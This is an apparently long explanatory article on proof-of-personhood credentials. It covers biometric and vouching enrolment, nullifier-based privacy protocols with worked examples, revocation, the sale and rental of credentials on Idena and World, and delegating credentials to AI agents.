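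A stricter threshold misses more duplicates, and the evidence on how many more is mixed. Daugman says that f can fall by a factor of 10,000 or more before the rate of missed matches doubles. But misses rose much faster in a NIST test of one algorithm, which used single eyes and 500,000 enrolled people. The algorithm missed 1.2% of enrolled people when 1% of searches for people who weren't enrolled produced a false match. Reducing those false matches to 0.1% raised the misses to 11.3%. Errors in the data may explain part of this increase, because a person recorded under two names produces a "false" match that no sensible threshold removes. The test database was also 2,000 times smaller than a database of a billion people.

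False matches may affect some ethnic groups more than others. Daugman found that iris patterns vary less in some groups, with West African irises among the less varied. A system that uses the same threshold for everyone would wrongly refuse people in those groups more often.

Faces are much worse than irises for this purpose. With a false-match rate of one in a thousand, which Daugman considers good for face recognition, a group of 38 people is more likely than not to contain a false match. Face recognition also fails to separate identical twins, whose irises differ as much as strangers' do.

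### Enrolling twice without fooling the match

A person can obtain two credentials even when every comparison is correct. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes someone who starts two enrolments at the same moment. Neither search finds a match, because the database doesn't yet contain the person, so both enrolments lead to a credential. The remedy is to reject a search result if the database has changed since the search began.

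An applicant could also submit a real code for the search and a blank one for storage, so the next search would find no match. According to its documents, World stores the same pieces it searched with, which should prevent this. Wang and colleagues could not determine from the published documents whether World also blocks simultaneous enrolments, and they did not audit the live system.

Tampering with an Orb would be more serious. The comparison only checks whether a code is new, and an invented code always looks new because it differs from every stored code in about half its bits. Someone who obtained an Orb's signing key could therefore enrol any number of people who don't exist. Tools for Humanity has published designs for the Orb, but as Adler and colleagues point out, publishing them doesn't prove that a particular device follows them.

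Staff can watch for contact lenses and repeated attempts, and BioBind's enrolment station has an attendant by default. World is moving away from staffed enrolment. After announcing layoffs, Tools for Humanity plans to shrink its presence in most of its markets and adapt the Orb for self-service (Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity*). Self-service makes the Orb's own test for a live eye more important.

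### Vouching by acquaintances

A vouching network starts with a few people the issuer already trusts. They vouch for people they know, who can then vouch for others. In BrightID, people connect by scanning each other's codes, in person or on a video call, and software looks for suspicious patterns in the connections. Proof of Humanity asks an applicant to publish a video, pay a deposit and find an existing member to vouch for them. Anyone can challenge the application, for example because the same face already appears in another entry, and an online jury rules on the challenge.

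Acquaintances can confirm that someone exists, but they often can't tell whether that person has already enrolled. A man could get one credential through his colleagues and another through his chess club, and everyone who vouched for him would have told the truth. Software may not detect the duplicate, because both sets of connections are real. Public videos help expose duplicates, but they also show everyone who the members are. AI-made video weakens any check that doesn't happen in person.

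Adler and colleagues suggest adding a simple biometric check to a vouching network, such as a private profile picture that only a few trusted contacts can see. Software could compare the pictures without revealing them. They acknowledge that some people choose this kind of network to avoid biometrics.

### Gatherings at the same moment

The computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed "pseudonym parties", which rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. People gather at many sites on the same day, the organisers close every entrance at the same time, and each person receives one credential on the way out. Attendees don't have to show a document or give a name, and they can check that the number of credentials issued at their site matches the number of people in the room. They have to come again when the credentials expire.

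A dishonest organiser could hand out extra credentials or report a gathering that never took place, so observers from other sites would need to attend. People who are ill, working or caring for someone would miss the gathering.

Idena holds the gathering online. At a fixed time, members around the world have a couple of minutes to solve puzzles called flips. Each flip shows the same pictures in two orders, and the member picks the order that tells a sensible story. The fixed time follows Douceur's point that a test can limit false identities only if everyone takes it at once. The method works as long as each account needs a person's full attention. Since AI agents now solve many visual puzzles, one person could probably run several accounts through the same session.

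In 2022, Proof of Humanity and Idena each had no more than a few tens of thousands of members, far fewer than World. Neither has shown that its method works for a large population.

### Who has to be trusted

Each method needs somebody to be honest at enrolment:

| Method | Who must be honest or competent | How one person gets two credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Passport chips and other documents | Every state whose documents the issuer accepts | A second nationality or a renewed document |
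| Orb | The maker and keepers of each device, and the parties that hold the split codes | A disguised eye or a tampered device |
| Vouching | Existing members, and any jury that settles disputes | Separate circles of acquaintances |
| Physical gathering | The organisers and observers at every site | Extra credentials from an organiser |
| Online session | The designers of the puzzles | Software that solves them |

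The methods also differ in how much damage a dishonest participant can do. A person with two nationalities gains one extra credential, and someone with several circles of friends gains a few. A corrupt passport office, a stolen Orb key or a fake gathering could produce thousands of credentials. An issuer should therefore put most of its effort into checking its own devices and staff rather than catching every dual national.

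### Several issuers, several credentials

Even if every issuer gives each person only one credential, someone who enrols with five issuers can hold five. Suppose 10,000 people sign a petition that accepts all five, and 200 of them sign with every credential they have. The petition then has 10,800 signatures, and those 200 people account for 9% of them instead of 2%. That could change a close result, but no one can sign more than five times.

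Adler and colleagues think it is worth letting people hold a few credentials each to avoid having a single issuer. A single issuer would decide who could take part online, and people who objected to its method would have no alternative. Losing a credential would also matter more. They recommend several issuers, each with a limit of one credential per person, so that each person's total stays small. They write that three credentials per person may not be ideal but are much less of a problem than 100.

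This argument depends on every issuer keeping to its limit. If four are strict and the fifth will sell anyone a thousand credentials, a service that accepts all five has no useful limit on how many credentials one person can use. The service should therefore judge its protection by the weakest issuer it accepts.

The paper suggests several ways to keep the total down:

- A service can accept only one issuer, or a few. This improves the count but excludes people who can't or won't enrol with those issuers.
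- It can accept issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Few people would qualify for both.
- Issuers that rely on the same document can check with one another whether an applicant has already used it.
- Credentials can expire quickly, which makes it harder for one person to collect and keep several.

The shared check works best when the issuers use the same evidence. Two issuers that accept the same state's identity card can compare card numbers, ideally without revealing anything else. Wang and colleagues cite a system called xDup that lets organisations look for duplicates across their records while keeping the records private. But an issuer that scans irises and one that reads passports have nothing to compare unless one starts collecting the same evidence as the other. Some applicants will also have chosen one issuer to avoid the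 other, so Adler and colleagues leave open when such cooperation is appropriate.

Short expiry also helps with lost credentials. An issuer that keeps no link between people and their credentials can't tell which credential to cancel when someone loses a phone. If it issued a replacement, whoever has the phone could keep using the original. If credentials expired after a month, the owner would wait at most a month for a new one, and could use a credential from another issuer in the meantime.

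## Proving personhood without being tracked

After enrolling, a person still has to use the credential, and the simplest way of doing so would let others track them. Suppose the issuer gave everyone a serial number and each website stored the numbers it had seen. Nobody could sign up twice, but two websites could compare their lists to find the users they share, and the issuer could put names to them. Adler and colleagues therefore set two requirements for a personhood credential:

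- Each issuer gives a person at most one credential and limits the damage from theft and transfer, for example by making credentials expire.
- The person has a separate pseudonym at each service. The issuer can't trace what they do, and services can't link their pseudonyms, even if all of them pool their records.

The second requirement has to cover collusion because a government that issues credentials may be able to force services to hand over their records.

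Limiting each person to one account conflicts with protecting their privacy. Enforcing the limit requires recognising a person who comes back for a second account, but if everyone can recognise that person, they have no privacy. Tokens like those in Privacy Pass protect privacy, but a website that receives two of them can't tell whether one person sent both. The solution is to let a service recognise its own returning users without letting anyone else recognise them.

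### The protocol

1. The person's phone picks a large random number and keeps it secret.
2. The phone turns the secret into a commitment and sends that to the issuer. A commitment is a number that fixes the secret without revealing it: nobody can work backwards from it, and the person can't later claim a different secret.
3. The issuer checks the person, then signs the commitment or adds it to a public list.
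4. At a service, the phone combines the secret with the service's name to make a nullifier. The same person always gets the same nullifier at that service and a different one everywhere else.
5. The phone sends the nullifier with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing more. Here the statement is that the secret belongs to someone who enrolled, and that the same secret produced this nullifier.
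6. The service checks the proof and looks for the nullifier among those it has stored. If it is new, the person gets an account.

World uses a public list whose entries, according to Tools for Humanity, are hashes of random secrets. A hash is the output of a scrambling function that nobody can reverse. A public list lets outsiders see how many credentials exist, whereas if an issuer signs commitments instead, only the issuer knows how many it has signed.

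World's software arranges the list in a Merkle tree, which lets a phone prove that an entry is on the list without working through all of it. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains at the top. For the proof, the phone needs only one neighbouring hash from each level, or 25 hashes for a list of up to 33 million entries.

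### Two people, two services

Suppose Alice and Ben both use a forum and an online petition. In this small version, everyone divides by 47 after each calculation and keeps only the remainder. Each person's commitment is 2 raised to the power of their secret. The forum's name stands for the number 3 and the petition's for 7. A person's nullifier for a service is that service's number raised to the power of their secret.

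| | Alice (secret 5) | Ben (secret 9) | Who sees these numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 32 | 42 | The issuer, and anyone who reads the list |
| Forum nullifier | 8 | 37 | The forum |
| Petition nullifier | 28 | 18 | The petition |

Alice's forum nullifier is 8, the remainder when 3⁵, or 243, is divided by the modulus. If she tries to open a second account with a new email address, her phone computes 8 again, and the forum already has that number. She can't send another number because her proof would fail, and she can't switch to another secret because the issuer has enrolled only one for her.

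If the forum and the petition compare records, the forum has 8 and 37 and the petition has 28 and 18, but they can't tell which numbers belong to the same person. The issuer knows that Alice sent 32, but can't get from 32 to 8 without her secret. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying every possibility, so real secrets are dozens of digits long.

A simpler proof shows how Alice can convince someone that she knows a secret without revealing it. Suppose she only wants to show that she knows the secret behind 32:

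1. Alice picks a random mask, 8, and sends 2⁸, which leaves 21.
2. The checker sends back a random challenge, 2.
3. Alice multiplies her secret by the challenge, adds the mask and sends the answer, 18.
4. The checker confirms that 2¹⁸ and 21 × 32 × 32 leave the same remainder, 25.

A cheat who doesn't know the secret could prepare an answer to one challenge but not to two, because two answers reveal the secret. Alice's answer to a challenge of 1 would have been 13, and subtracting that from 18, her answer to a challenge of 2, gives the secret, 5. So anyone who can answer every challenge must know the secret. The checker learns nothing about it, because the checker could have produced the same numbers alone by choosing 2 and 18 first and then working out the 21 that fits them.

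This small proof still reveals that 32 is Alice's commitment. The full proof hides that too, showing only that her secret belongs to some entry on the list. The phone also generates the challenge itself by hashing its first message, so it can send everything at once.

### What goes into a nullifier

The inputs combined with the secret determine what the service can count. In World's system, a nullifier depends on the user, the service and the action, according to World ID's code documentation (*world_id_primitives*). Someone who votes in two polls on the same website therefore leaves two nullifiers that nobody can match. Adler and colleagues also allow for services that let each person have, say, three accounts with no visible connection. One way to do this is to add a counter that runs from 1 to 3. Adding the month would let a service count each person once a month, but someone it banned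 in May could return in June.

Leaving the service's name out of the nullifier would let services link the same person's visits. Porcelli points out this problem in MoLE, a draft protocol for credentials built into web browsers. Its nullifier depends on the credential and the time period but not on the website, so someone who wants to use two websites in the same period must either show both the same number or give up one of them.

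The phone also has to verify which service is asking. If the forum could pose as the petition when requesting a nullifier, Alice's phone would send it 28, her nullifier for the petition, and the two services could match her accounts. Coinlive reports that in 2026 World added a register of the services that request proofs, so that apps can identify who is asking.

Developers can make the simpler mistake of using the wrong nullifier. World's software also produces "session nullifiers", which are similar to a nonce, a number that marks a single request. According to World's documentation, they do not guarantee uniqueness as ordinary nullifiers do. A petition that relied on them to catch repeat signatures could count Alice every time she signed.

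### A formal definition of proof of personhood

In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) aim to give such systems a rigorous foundation, using two types of credential. A trusted authority issues a personhood credential, which attests that someone is unique and may add basic attributes such as age. People issue "verifiable relationship credentials" to one another to record reputation and dealings in the real world.

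They define security through "ideal functionalities", a standard method in cryptography. It starts by imagining a perfectly honest clerk who does the whole job, such as enrolling people and confirming that a voter hasn't already voted, and tells nobody anything else. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing against it that would be impossible against the clerk. Choudhuri and colleagues' definitions cover three properties:

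- Sybil resistance, meaning that nobody can pass as more people than their credentials allow.
- Authenticated personhood, meaning that a valid proof must come from someone with a real credential.
- Unlinkability across contexts, meaning that nobody can connect one person's proofs at different services.

The paper then builds efficient protocols from the two credentials and zero-knowledge proofs, and shows that they meet the definitions. This is stronger evidence than a list of failed attacks, because it also covers attacks nobody has thought of. But it applies only to the cryptography, because the framework assumes the authorities are trustworthy. It doesn't protect against a passport office that sells documents for people who don't exist.

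LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a demonstration that combines personhood credentials with relationship credentials. Alice and Bob issue relationship credentials to each other, each vouching that the other contributes to open-source software. Alice then requests contributor access to the Hiero project. She presents her personhood credential, which shows that she is a real person, and the credential from Bob, which supports her claim to be a contributor.

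Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026), in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, propose using such proofs for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Montgomery also co-wrote the framework. Kernel maintainers can't easily tell whether a stranger who offers a change is an attacker. A personhood credential alone wouldn't help much, because the attackers mentioned in the paper, such as North Koreans working under false identities, are real people, so the proposal has to rely mainly on the relationship credential.

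People can vouch falsely. A related specification, OpenVTC's *Personhood Credential (PHC)*, reduces this problem with a proof that both parties to a relationship hold personhood credentials from the same community. The proof doesn't name either party. People who collude could still vouch for one another, but they couldn't invent additional people to vouch for them.

### How long a proof takes on a phone

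Proofs are now fast enough for everyday use. World released its toolkit, ProveKit, to outside developers in September 2026. In World's own benchmarks, reported by The Block (2026), an ordinary phone made a proof in seconds and a low-end phone took less than half a minute. According to The Next Web's *World open-sources ProveKit to bring private ID checks to everyday smartphones*, developers can use ProveKit to let people prove their age, nationality or possession of a valid identity document. Waiting half a minute is bearable when opening an account but not on every page, so a service would probably ask for a proof once and then rely on an ordinary login.

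In figures cited by Porcelli, Google's system, Longfellow, takes less than a second to prove that someone's phone holds a digital document with a valid signature that has neither expired nor been revoked. Google made its zero-knowledge libraries open source in July 2025, partly to support age checks in the EU, according to Stapelberg (2025), in *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*. The two companies' times come from different tests of different proofs, so they don't show which system is faster.

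Older designs for anonymous credentials needed special kinds of signature. Google and Microsoft have both found ways to use the ordinary signatures on existing credentials, according to *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025). A state could therefore keep its digital driving licences unchanged, and the phone would do the extra computation.

But Longfellow's published version doesn't produce nullifiers, so it can show a website that a visitor holds a valid document, but not whether they have already signed up. It also has to disclose at least one fact from the document, although proof of personhood needs none. The EU's specifications for zero-knowledge proofs in its digital identity wallet also leave out pseudonyms, and the reference version of the wallet app has the proofs switched off.

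Porcelli therefore proposes a stopgap for the EU. The wallet shows the state's identity data to one issuer, which returns a limited number of blind-signed tokens, and the person spends one for each session on a website. If a website accepts two issuers that give out 30 and 50 tokens per period, one person can appear as at most 80 different visitors there in that period. This limit doesn't hold yet, because the issuer counts each person's tokens using a pseudonym from the wallet, and under current plans people can delete a pseudonym and get another, along with another batch of tokens.

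### Network addresses, timing and small groups

The mathematics prevents anyone from matching nullifiers, but other information can still link accounts. If Alice visits the forum and the petition from home, both receive the same network address, which the Tor network would hide. Websites can also recognise people by their browser settings or a reused email address. Adler and colleagues accept that personhood credentials don't solve this kind of tracking, though they may reduce it when they replace an email address or phone number.

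Timing can also reveal who someone is, as it can with Privacy Pass. In Porcelli's design, the issuer knows when each person collects tokens, so a browser should collect them well before its user needs them.

With a public list, the phone doesn't need to contact the issuer to make a proof, but it may contact other parties. World ID's *world-id-authenticator 0.9.0*, the code that makes proofs on the user's side, needs the hashes that connect the user's entry to the top of the tree. If it hasn't saved a copy, it fetches them from a server called an indexer. Whoever runs the indexer could then learn which account is about to be used and when, though not necessarily where. Saving a copy in advance is better for both privacy and speed.

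Even a perfect proof hides a person only among the people who could have made the same proof. Suppose an issuer has enrolled 200,000 people, and the forum also asks for proof of living in a certain town and being over 65. If 0.1% of those enrolled live there and 15% of them are over 65, Alice is one of 30 people, and a post about her grandchildren may be enough to identify her. Even without these extra requirements, a token shows which issuer it came from. If each EU country has its own issuer, the token also reveals the visitor's country. Researchers are working on proofs that hide the issuer too.

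A dishonest issuer can make the group as small as it likes. If it used a key for Alice alone, every token signed with that key would be hers. To prevent this, issuers should publish their keys, and people's software should refuse any others. An issuer could still show Alice a different list of keys from everyone else's, so her phone should also check that everyone sees the same list.

### When the secret gets lost or stolen

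Someone who loses the phone holding the only copy of their secret can't make another proof. Enrolling again with a new secret would restore access but would also produce new nullifiers, so the person could open a second account everywhere.

The protocol starts with a random number because calculating the secret from something permanent, such as a passport number, would let a state track its citizens. The state knows their passport numbers, so it could calculate each citizen's nullifier at every service and look for it in that service's records. A permanent number would, however, let a new phone produce the same nullifiers as the old one.

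A random secret can still leak. Anyone who learns that Alice's secret is 5 can calculate 8 and 28 and find her accounts at both services, including those she opened years earlier. World's older white paper, as copied by WorldDAO, promises anonymity among everyone enrolled only "so long as the private key does not leak".

World's newer system brings in a committee of computers, called nodes, to help make each nullifier. The method, an oblivious pseudorandom function, resembles the blind signature in Privacy Pass:

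1. The phone disguises its input and sends it to the nodes.
2. Each node applies its own share of a key that no single node holds.
3. The phone combines the replies and removes the disguise.

A nullifier now depends on both the person's input and the committee's key. According to the Ethereum Foundation's general account of this design, the committee doesn't learn the person's identifier, and a thief with only the leaked secret can't reconstruct past nullifiers without the committee's help. But if enough nodes collude, they can reconstruct every nullifier for any identifier they have on record. A committee also makes it less dangerous to start from a passport number, because a state with a list of those numbers would still need enough nodes to cooperate. But people have to trust the nodes not to collude, much as they have to trust the parties that hold the pieces of World's iris codes.

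A World ID used to be tied to one device, but since April 2026 it has been an account with keys that the owner can replace, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. Someone with a phone and a tablet can use one to cancel the key on the other. Since the nullifier depends on the user, not the device's key, a replacement key shouldn't allow a second sign-up. People can also name a recovery agent in case they lose all their keys, Coinlive reports. That agent needs the power to restore access to the account, so people have good reason to choose one carefully.

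### Revoking a credential

An issuer may need to cancel a credential because somebody stole it or obtained it by fraud. *A Scalable, Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Identity and Verifiable Data Sharing Framework* (2025) aims to let services check whether a credential is still valid without learning whose it is. If the commitments are on a public list, the issuer can cancel a credential by deleting its commitment. The next proof then fails because the secret no longer matches any commitment on the list.

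To do this, the issuer has to know which commitment to delete. If it keeps a record that Alice sent 32, the loss of privacy is limited because services never see that number. But the record shows that she has a credential, and if her secret later leaked, anyone with both the secret and the record could link her name to her accounts. Adler and colleagues say that the minimum information an issuer must keep depends on which kinds of recovery and revocation it offers.

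If the forum checked for revocation by asking the issuer about one particular credential, the issuer would learn who was visiting. Porcelli proposes downloading the whole list of revoked credentials instead, so the request doesn't single anyone out. With Longfellow, the proof itself can show that a document is still valid.

Revocation doesn't close existing accounts. If the issuer cancels Ben's credential after he joins the forum, the forum still has an account under 37, and nobody can tell it that 37 was his. For revocation to affect existing accounts, a service has to ask for a fresh proof with the same nullifier periodically, perhaps once a month, and remove verified status from any account whose owner can't provide one.

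A service can also ban someone without involving the issuer. If the forum blocks 37, Ben can't come back under another name, even though the forum never learns who he is. With Porcelli's tokens, a visitor who breaks the rules can use another token and return, because the website sees only an unrelated number for each session and the issuer sees who collects tokens but not what they do with them.

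### Services that ask for more anyway

None of this protects people from a service that asks for their identity. Services that check ages often want a photo of a passport or driving licence, and the companies that store these photos are attractive targets. According to Unchained, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported in September 2026 that a criminal service was selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licences, apparently stolen from an identity-verification company. If the company had used zero-knowledge proofs instead, it would not have held the scans.

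A service may still prefer the scan because the law requires it to know its customers, because it wants the data, or because its supplier works that way. According to research Porcelli cites, one supplier serves more than 60% of the websites that carry age checks in the US states that require them. That supplier often asks for a face photo, a government document and the website the person wants to visit, which together create the kind of record that personhood credentials aim to avoid.

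From 24 December 2026, the EU will require organisations to register if they want data from people's digital identity wallets, and the reference wallet already checks the registration of whoever is asking. These controls don't cover ordinary web forms. If Alice has to type her email address into both the forum and the petition, their operators can use it to match her accounts without breaking the cryptography.

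## When a credential is sold, lent or handed to an AI agent

A valid proof shows that somebody enrolled, but it doesn't show that the same person is using the credential now. Anyone who has the phone that holds the credential and can unlock it can make the same proof. Theft is easier to deal with than selling or renting, because the victim wants the credential back and will help the issuer cancel it. Someone who sells or rents out a credential helps the buyer instead, and the cryptography that protects honest users from tracking also hides the transfer.

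### Rented people on Idena

The best evidence comes from Idena, the network whose members earned tokens by solving picture puzzles at a fixed time every one to three weeks. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, followed the network from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. The puzzles kept bots out in those years, and the time limit held even unusually quick people to two or three accounts.

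But groups of accounts began sending their rewards to the same wallet at the same moment, which suggested that one program held many people's keys. In December 2020 an operator in Russia admitted to finding more than 500 people willing to attend the sessions for pay. Some participants used altered software that hid their own account's secret key from them. Ohlhaver and colleagues call these people "puppets".

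The business was profitable because the rewards far exceeded local wages. An account earned a median of $14 for about 15 minutes' work. The median wage for 15 minutes was about 55 cents in Russia and 18 cents in Indonesia, where another operator ran more than 1,400 paid accounts.

Idena had a good defence against outright sale. It locked 20% of each account's earnings as a deposit, and anyone with the account's key could close the account by withdrawing the deposit. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore take the buyer's money and then close the account. Renting avoided this risk because the operator kept paying the participants and they kept turning up. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards.

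The researchers inferred this control from the pattern of transactions and could not see what operators paid people privately. Informed members who chose to pool their accounts would have left a similar pattern. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that a voluntary service of that size would also have produced advertisements and complaints, and they found almost none. Nikulin founded Idena, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

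### The trade in World accounts

Much less is known about World. Gizmodo relayed a 2023 report that people in China were buying iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. World replied that the sellers were transferring verified World IDs, not iris scans. That is still a problem for websites, because a buyer can use a World ID to produce valid proofs, which an image of an iris alone doesn't allow. In June 2026 the blockchain investigator ZachXBT alleged that a black market in verified accounts had weakened the project's purpose, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*. The article gives no price, so the only figure available here is the second-hand one from 2023.

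A critic quoted in Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication* argues that companies shouldn't rely on a network that recruited people with about $40 in tokens. World responded by citing its recent upgrade, which helps with lost phones but doesn't address why people enrolled. Someone who signed up for the money and has nowhere to use the credential will probably sell it cheaply. The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents* reports that World is now phasing out the token rewards and turning to paid verification. This should mean fewer people enroll for the money, but it doesn't affect those who already have.

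### What ten thousand identities cost

The table compares an assumed price of $20 for a stolen or purchased credential with the lowest reported prices for other things an attacker might buy. The Gmail price comes from DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers*.

| What the attacker buys | Price each | Price of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA solution, 2010 | $0.001 | $10 |
| Gmail account | $1.37 | $13,700 |
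| Personhood credential (assumed) | $20 | $200,000 |
| World account, 2023 | $30 | $300,000 |

On these figures, a credential costs 20,000 times as much as a CAPTCHA solution. The gap per account is smaller, because a credential works at many services until it expires, while a CAPTCHA solution works only once. An attacker who used each credential at 50 services would pay 40 cents per account, still 400 times the price of a solution. Bans also cost the attacker more with credentials, because returning to a service that has blocked a nullifier requires buying another credential, whereas a banned bot can get past the next CAPTCHA for a tenth of a cent.

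Whether that is enough depends on what an account is worth. If fraud earns $10 per account, an attacker with a $20 credential breaks even after using it at two services and profits at the third. In the 1999 Slashdot poll, every school without a voting bot received fewer than 1,000 votes, so about 1,000 credentials, costing $20,000, would probably have been enough to win. Few students would pay that to win a website poll, but a company or campaign might pay it to sway a public consultation.

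Renting may be far cheaper than buying. At the wages in the Idena study, hiring 10,000 people would cost about $1,800 per session in Indonesia and $5,500 in Russia, not counting the work of finding and supervising them. That many people would have been nearly two-thirds of Idena's network at its peak of 15,778 accounts, but they are less than 0.1% of the people World has enrolled. Credentials therefore make large-scale deception much more expensive, but they don't stop a buyer with money and a good reason to spend it.

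### Making transfer harder

A service can ask for a new face check to see whether the person using a credential is the one who enrolled. World began piloting such a check, Face Auth, in September 2024 to reduce sales and thefts of World IDs (Haig, *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*). The user takes a selfie, and the phone compares it with the face image from the Orb. The comparison happens entirely on the phone, according to World's press release in The Manila Times (2024). Face Auth is stricter than World's separate Selfie Check, which ranks below both an official document and an Orb scan in Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*.

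A face check can stop someone who bought an account outright, but it does little against renting, because the holder can look into the camera whenever the renter asks. Idena demanded more than a selfie at every session, and people still took part for the money. Attackers can also feed a phone false video. NASCUS's *Dark Web Identity Trading in Cheap ‘Full Identity Packs’ Undermine Biometric Security* (2026) reports that criminals sell an identity scan with a matching selfie for the price of a takeaway, and use camera-emulation tools against checks that require live video. Those packs are for opening accounts at banks and similar firms, but anyone selling a World ID could also supply pictures of their own face.

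These checks take up honest users' time and sometimes wrongly reject them. If a service checked a million people every month and the software wrongly rejected 1% of them, 10,000 people a month would need another way in. Age, injury and surgery can change a face, so some of the same people would fail repeatedly. WorldDAO lets each service choose its check, because stricter checks are also less convenient for users.

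Hardware binding keeps the secret in a protected chip, so a seller has to hand over the phone. If a second-hand phone costs $50, a $20 credential costs the buyer $70, and 10,000 of them cost $700,000. A seller could still keep the phone and approve the buyer's requests remotely. Honest users lose their credential when they lose the phone, and people who share a phone may not be able to enrol separately. World's move to replaceable keys helps these users but gives up some of the protection against selling.

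Rate limits make each purchased credential less useful. A spammer who earns a hundredth of a cent per message has to send 200,000 messages to recover the $20 spent on a credential. With a limit of 100 messages a day, that would take more than five years. Most people would never notice such a limit, but it would hinder a volunteer who answers hundreds of questions or a club secretary who writes to every member.

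Penalties for the holder are the hardest to apply fairly. An issuer could refuse to enrol a seller again, but a service sees only a nullifier and can't tell the issuer whose credential it was. Even if it could, the apparent seller might be the victim of a theft or a violent partner. Idena's deposit worked without proof of a sale, but members who repeatedly missed or failed sessions also lost the whole deposit. A later change let pool operators withdraw the deposits of the people they managed, so the money meant to discourage sellers could go to the operators.

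### Letting an AI agent act for someone

Handing a credential to software is not always cheating. Marta Nowak, whose agent books restaurant tables, may want it to use a booking site that admits only real people. If she gave the agent her secret, it could do anything she can, and so could anyone who broke into it. With delegation, the agent has a key of its own:

1. The agent creates a pair of keys and gives Marta the public one.
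2. Marta proves that she has a personhood credential and signs a record naming that key. The record also sets limits, such as one table, a deposit of up to €40 and an expiry at midnight.
3. The agent contacts the booking site, which sends it a random challenge.
4. The agent signs the challenge with its own key and presents Marta's record.
5. The site checks both signatures, the limits and whether Marta has withdrawn permission. It then counts the booking against her allowance, not the agent's.

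World's AgentKit, which launched in beta in March 2026, provides part of this. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, a verified person can delegate their World ID to an agent, which can then prove that a unique human is behind it. The search service Exa already accepts such agents. Exa's *World AgentKit* says the owner first uses the World App to enter the agent's wallet address in a register called AgentBook. When the agent requests a search, Exa sends a challenge, checks the agent's signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous code for the human. Each human gets 100 free searches a month, however many agents they have, and after that the agents have to pay.

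World also tested this limit by offering 500 hats through an online shop, one per verified person. Agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders, and a person with several agents was still entitled to only one hat, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*. A buyer in Kyoto writes in *I Bought a $100 Hat for $0* that the discount covered the full price. The sale showed that AgentKit can count World IDs, but someone who had bought a second World ID for $30 could have used it to claim another $100 hat, so the sale could not show that 500 different people wanted one.

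AgentKit could make renting a credential easier. The holder can register any wallet address, so they could approve a stranger's agent for a fee while keeping their own phone and credential. A face check at registration wouldn't prevent this, because the holder would be there to pass it.

Something similar happened on Idena, which in March 2021 began letting operators manage other people's accounts openly, partly so that everyone could see the pools. Operators had previously needed to run a separate program for each account, but now one program could serve a whole pool. Suppose each account brought in $10 after the cost of the participant's time, and each program cost $2 to run. A pool of 500 accounts would have made $4,000 before the change and $4,998 after it. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network.

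Idena's voting rules limited the damage. An account that joined a pool gave up its separate vote, so in May 2022 the large pools held 61% of accounts but only about 2.4% of votes. A service that allows delegation could likewise let agents do delegated work but not vote.

Exa's arrangement also gives up some privacy. Two agents with the same owner are linked to the same anonymous code, which any service that uses AgentKit can look up. Two services could therefore probably tell that both agents belong to one person. Using a separate nullifier for each service would prevent this.

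### Open standards and what is in use

Exa's check doesn't cover the limits in Marta's record, because AgentBook shows that a person stands behind the agent but not what the agent may do. OAuth, the open standard that lets someone connect an app to their calendar without sharing a password, handles limits better because it gives the app a token that permits only certain actions. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, judge that OAuth works well when one person authorises one agent but has no way to verify a longer chain. If Marta's agent hires a booking agent that hires a payment agent, each agent should be able to lower her €40 limit but not raise it. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard that lets the restaurant check that the limit hasn't been raised.

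Current practice is often much cruder. In one cited survey, only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys, which makes it hard to tell who or what used a service.

Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS) is an open framework for establishing an agent's identity, who sent it and whether that person authorised the task, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*. The identity company Vouched donated it to the foundation in March 2026. *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a standard statement that a verified human is at the start of a delegation chain, but leaves others to decide how to verify that person.

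World's announcements mix working products with plans. Crowdfund Insider lists several partners, including the identity company Okta, the software platform Vercel and Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents. Abrams (2026), in *World launches World ID suite for banks*, notes that World named design partners for its financial product in October but did not name any bank that uses it.

| Tool | What it adds | Status in late 2026 |
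|---|---|---|
| AgentKit at Exa | Free searches, counted per person | In use |
| World ID at Browserbase | Agents count as verified traffic | Integrated, according to World's partner list |
| Human approval step at Vercel | A person approves a step in an agent's work | Available to developers |
| Okta's Human Principal | A link between agents and people | In development |
| World ID for banks | Identity app, video-call check and AgentKit together | Launched, with no bank named |
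| OAuth | Limited permission for one agent | In wide use |
| KYA-OS | Identity and delegation for agents | In development |
| Verified Human Root | A verified human at the start of a chain | Draft from August 2026 |

Signed requests, which some websites now reward, complement these tools by identifying the company that runs an agent.

### Accountability or a human present

Once verified people can send agents, a valid credential no longer separates human visitors from software. One response is for services to ask who is responsible for a visitor instead of whether the visitor is human. The search service Exa, for example, loses nothing if a program makes the search, but it loses money if one person collects a thousand free allowances. Charging a small fee would slow that person down without revealing how many people were involved. Quartz points out that tracing a thousand agents to one person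 provides information that a fee does not.

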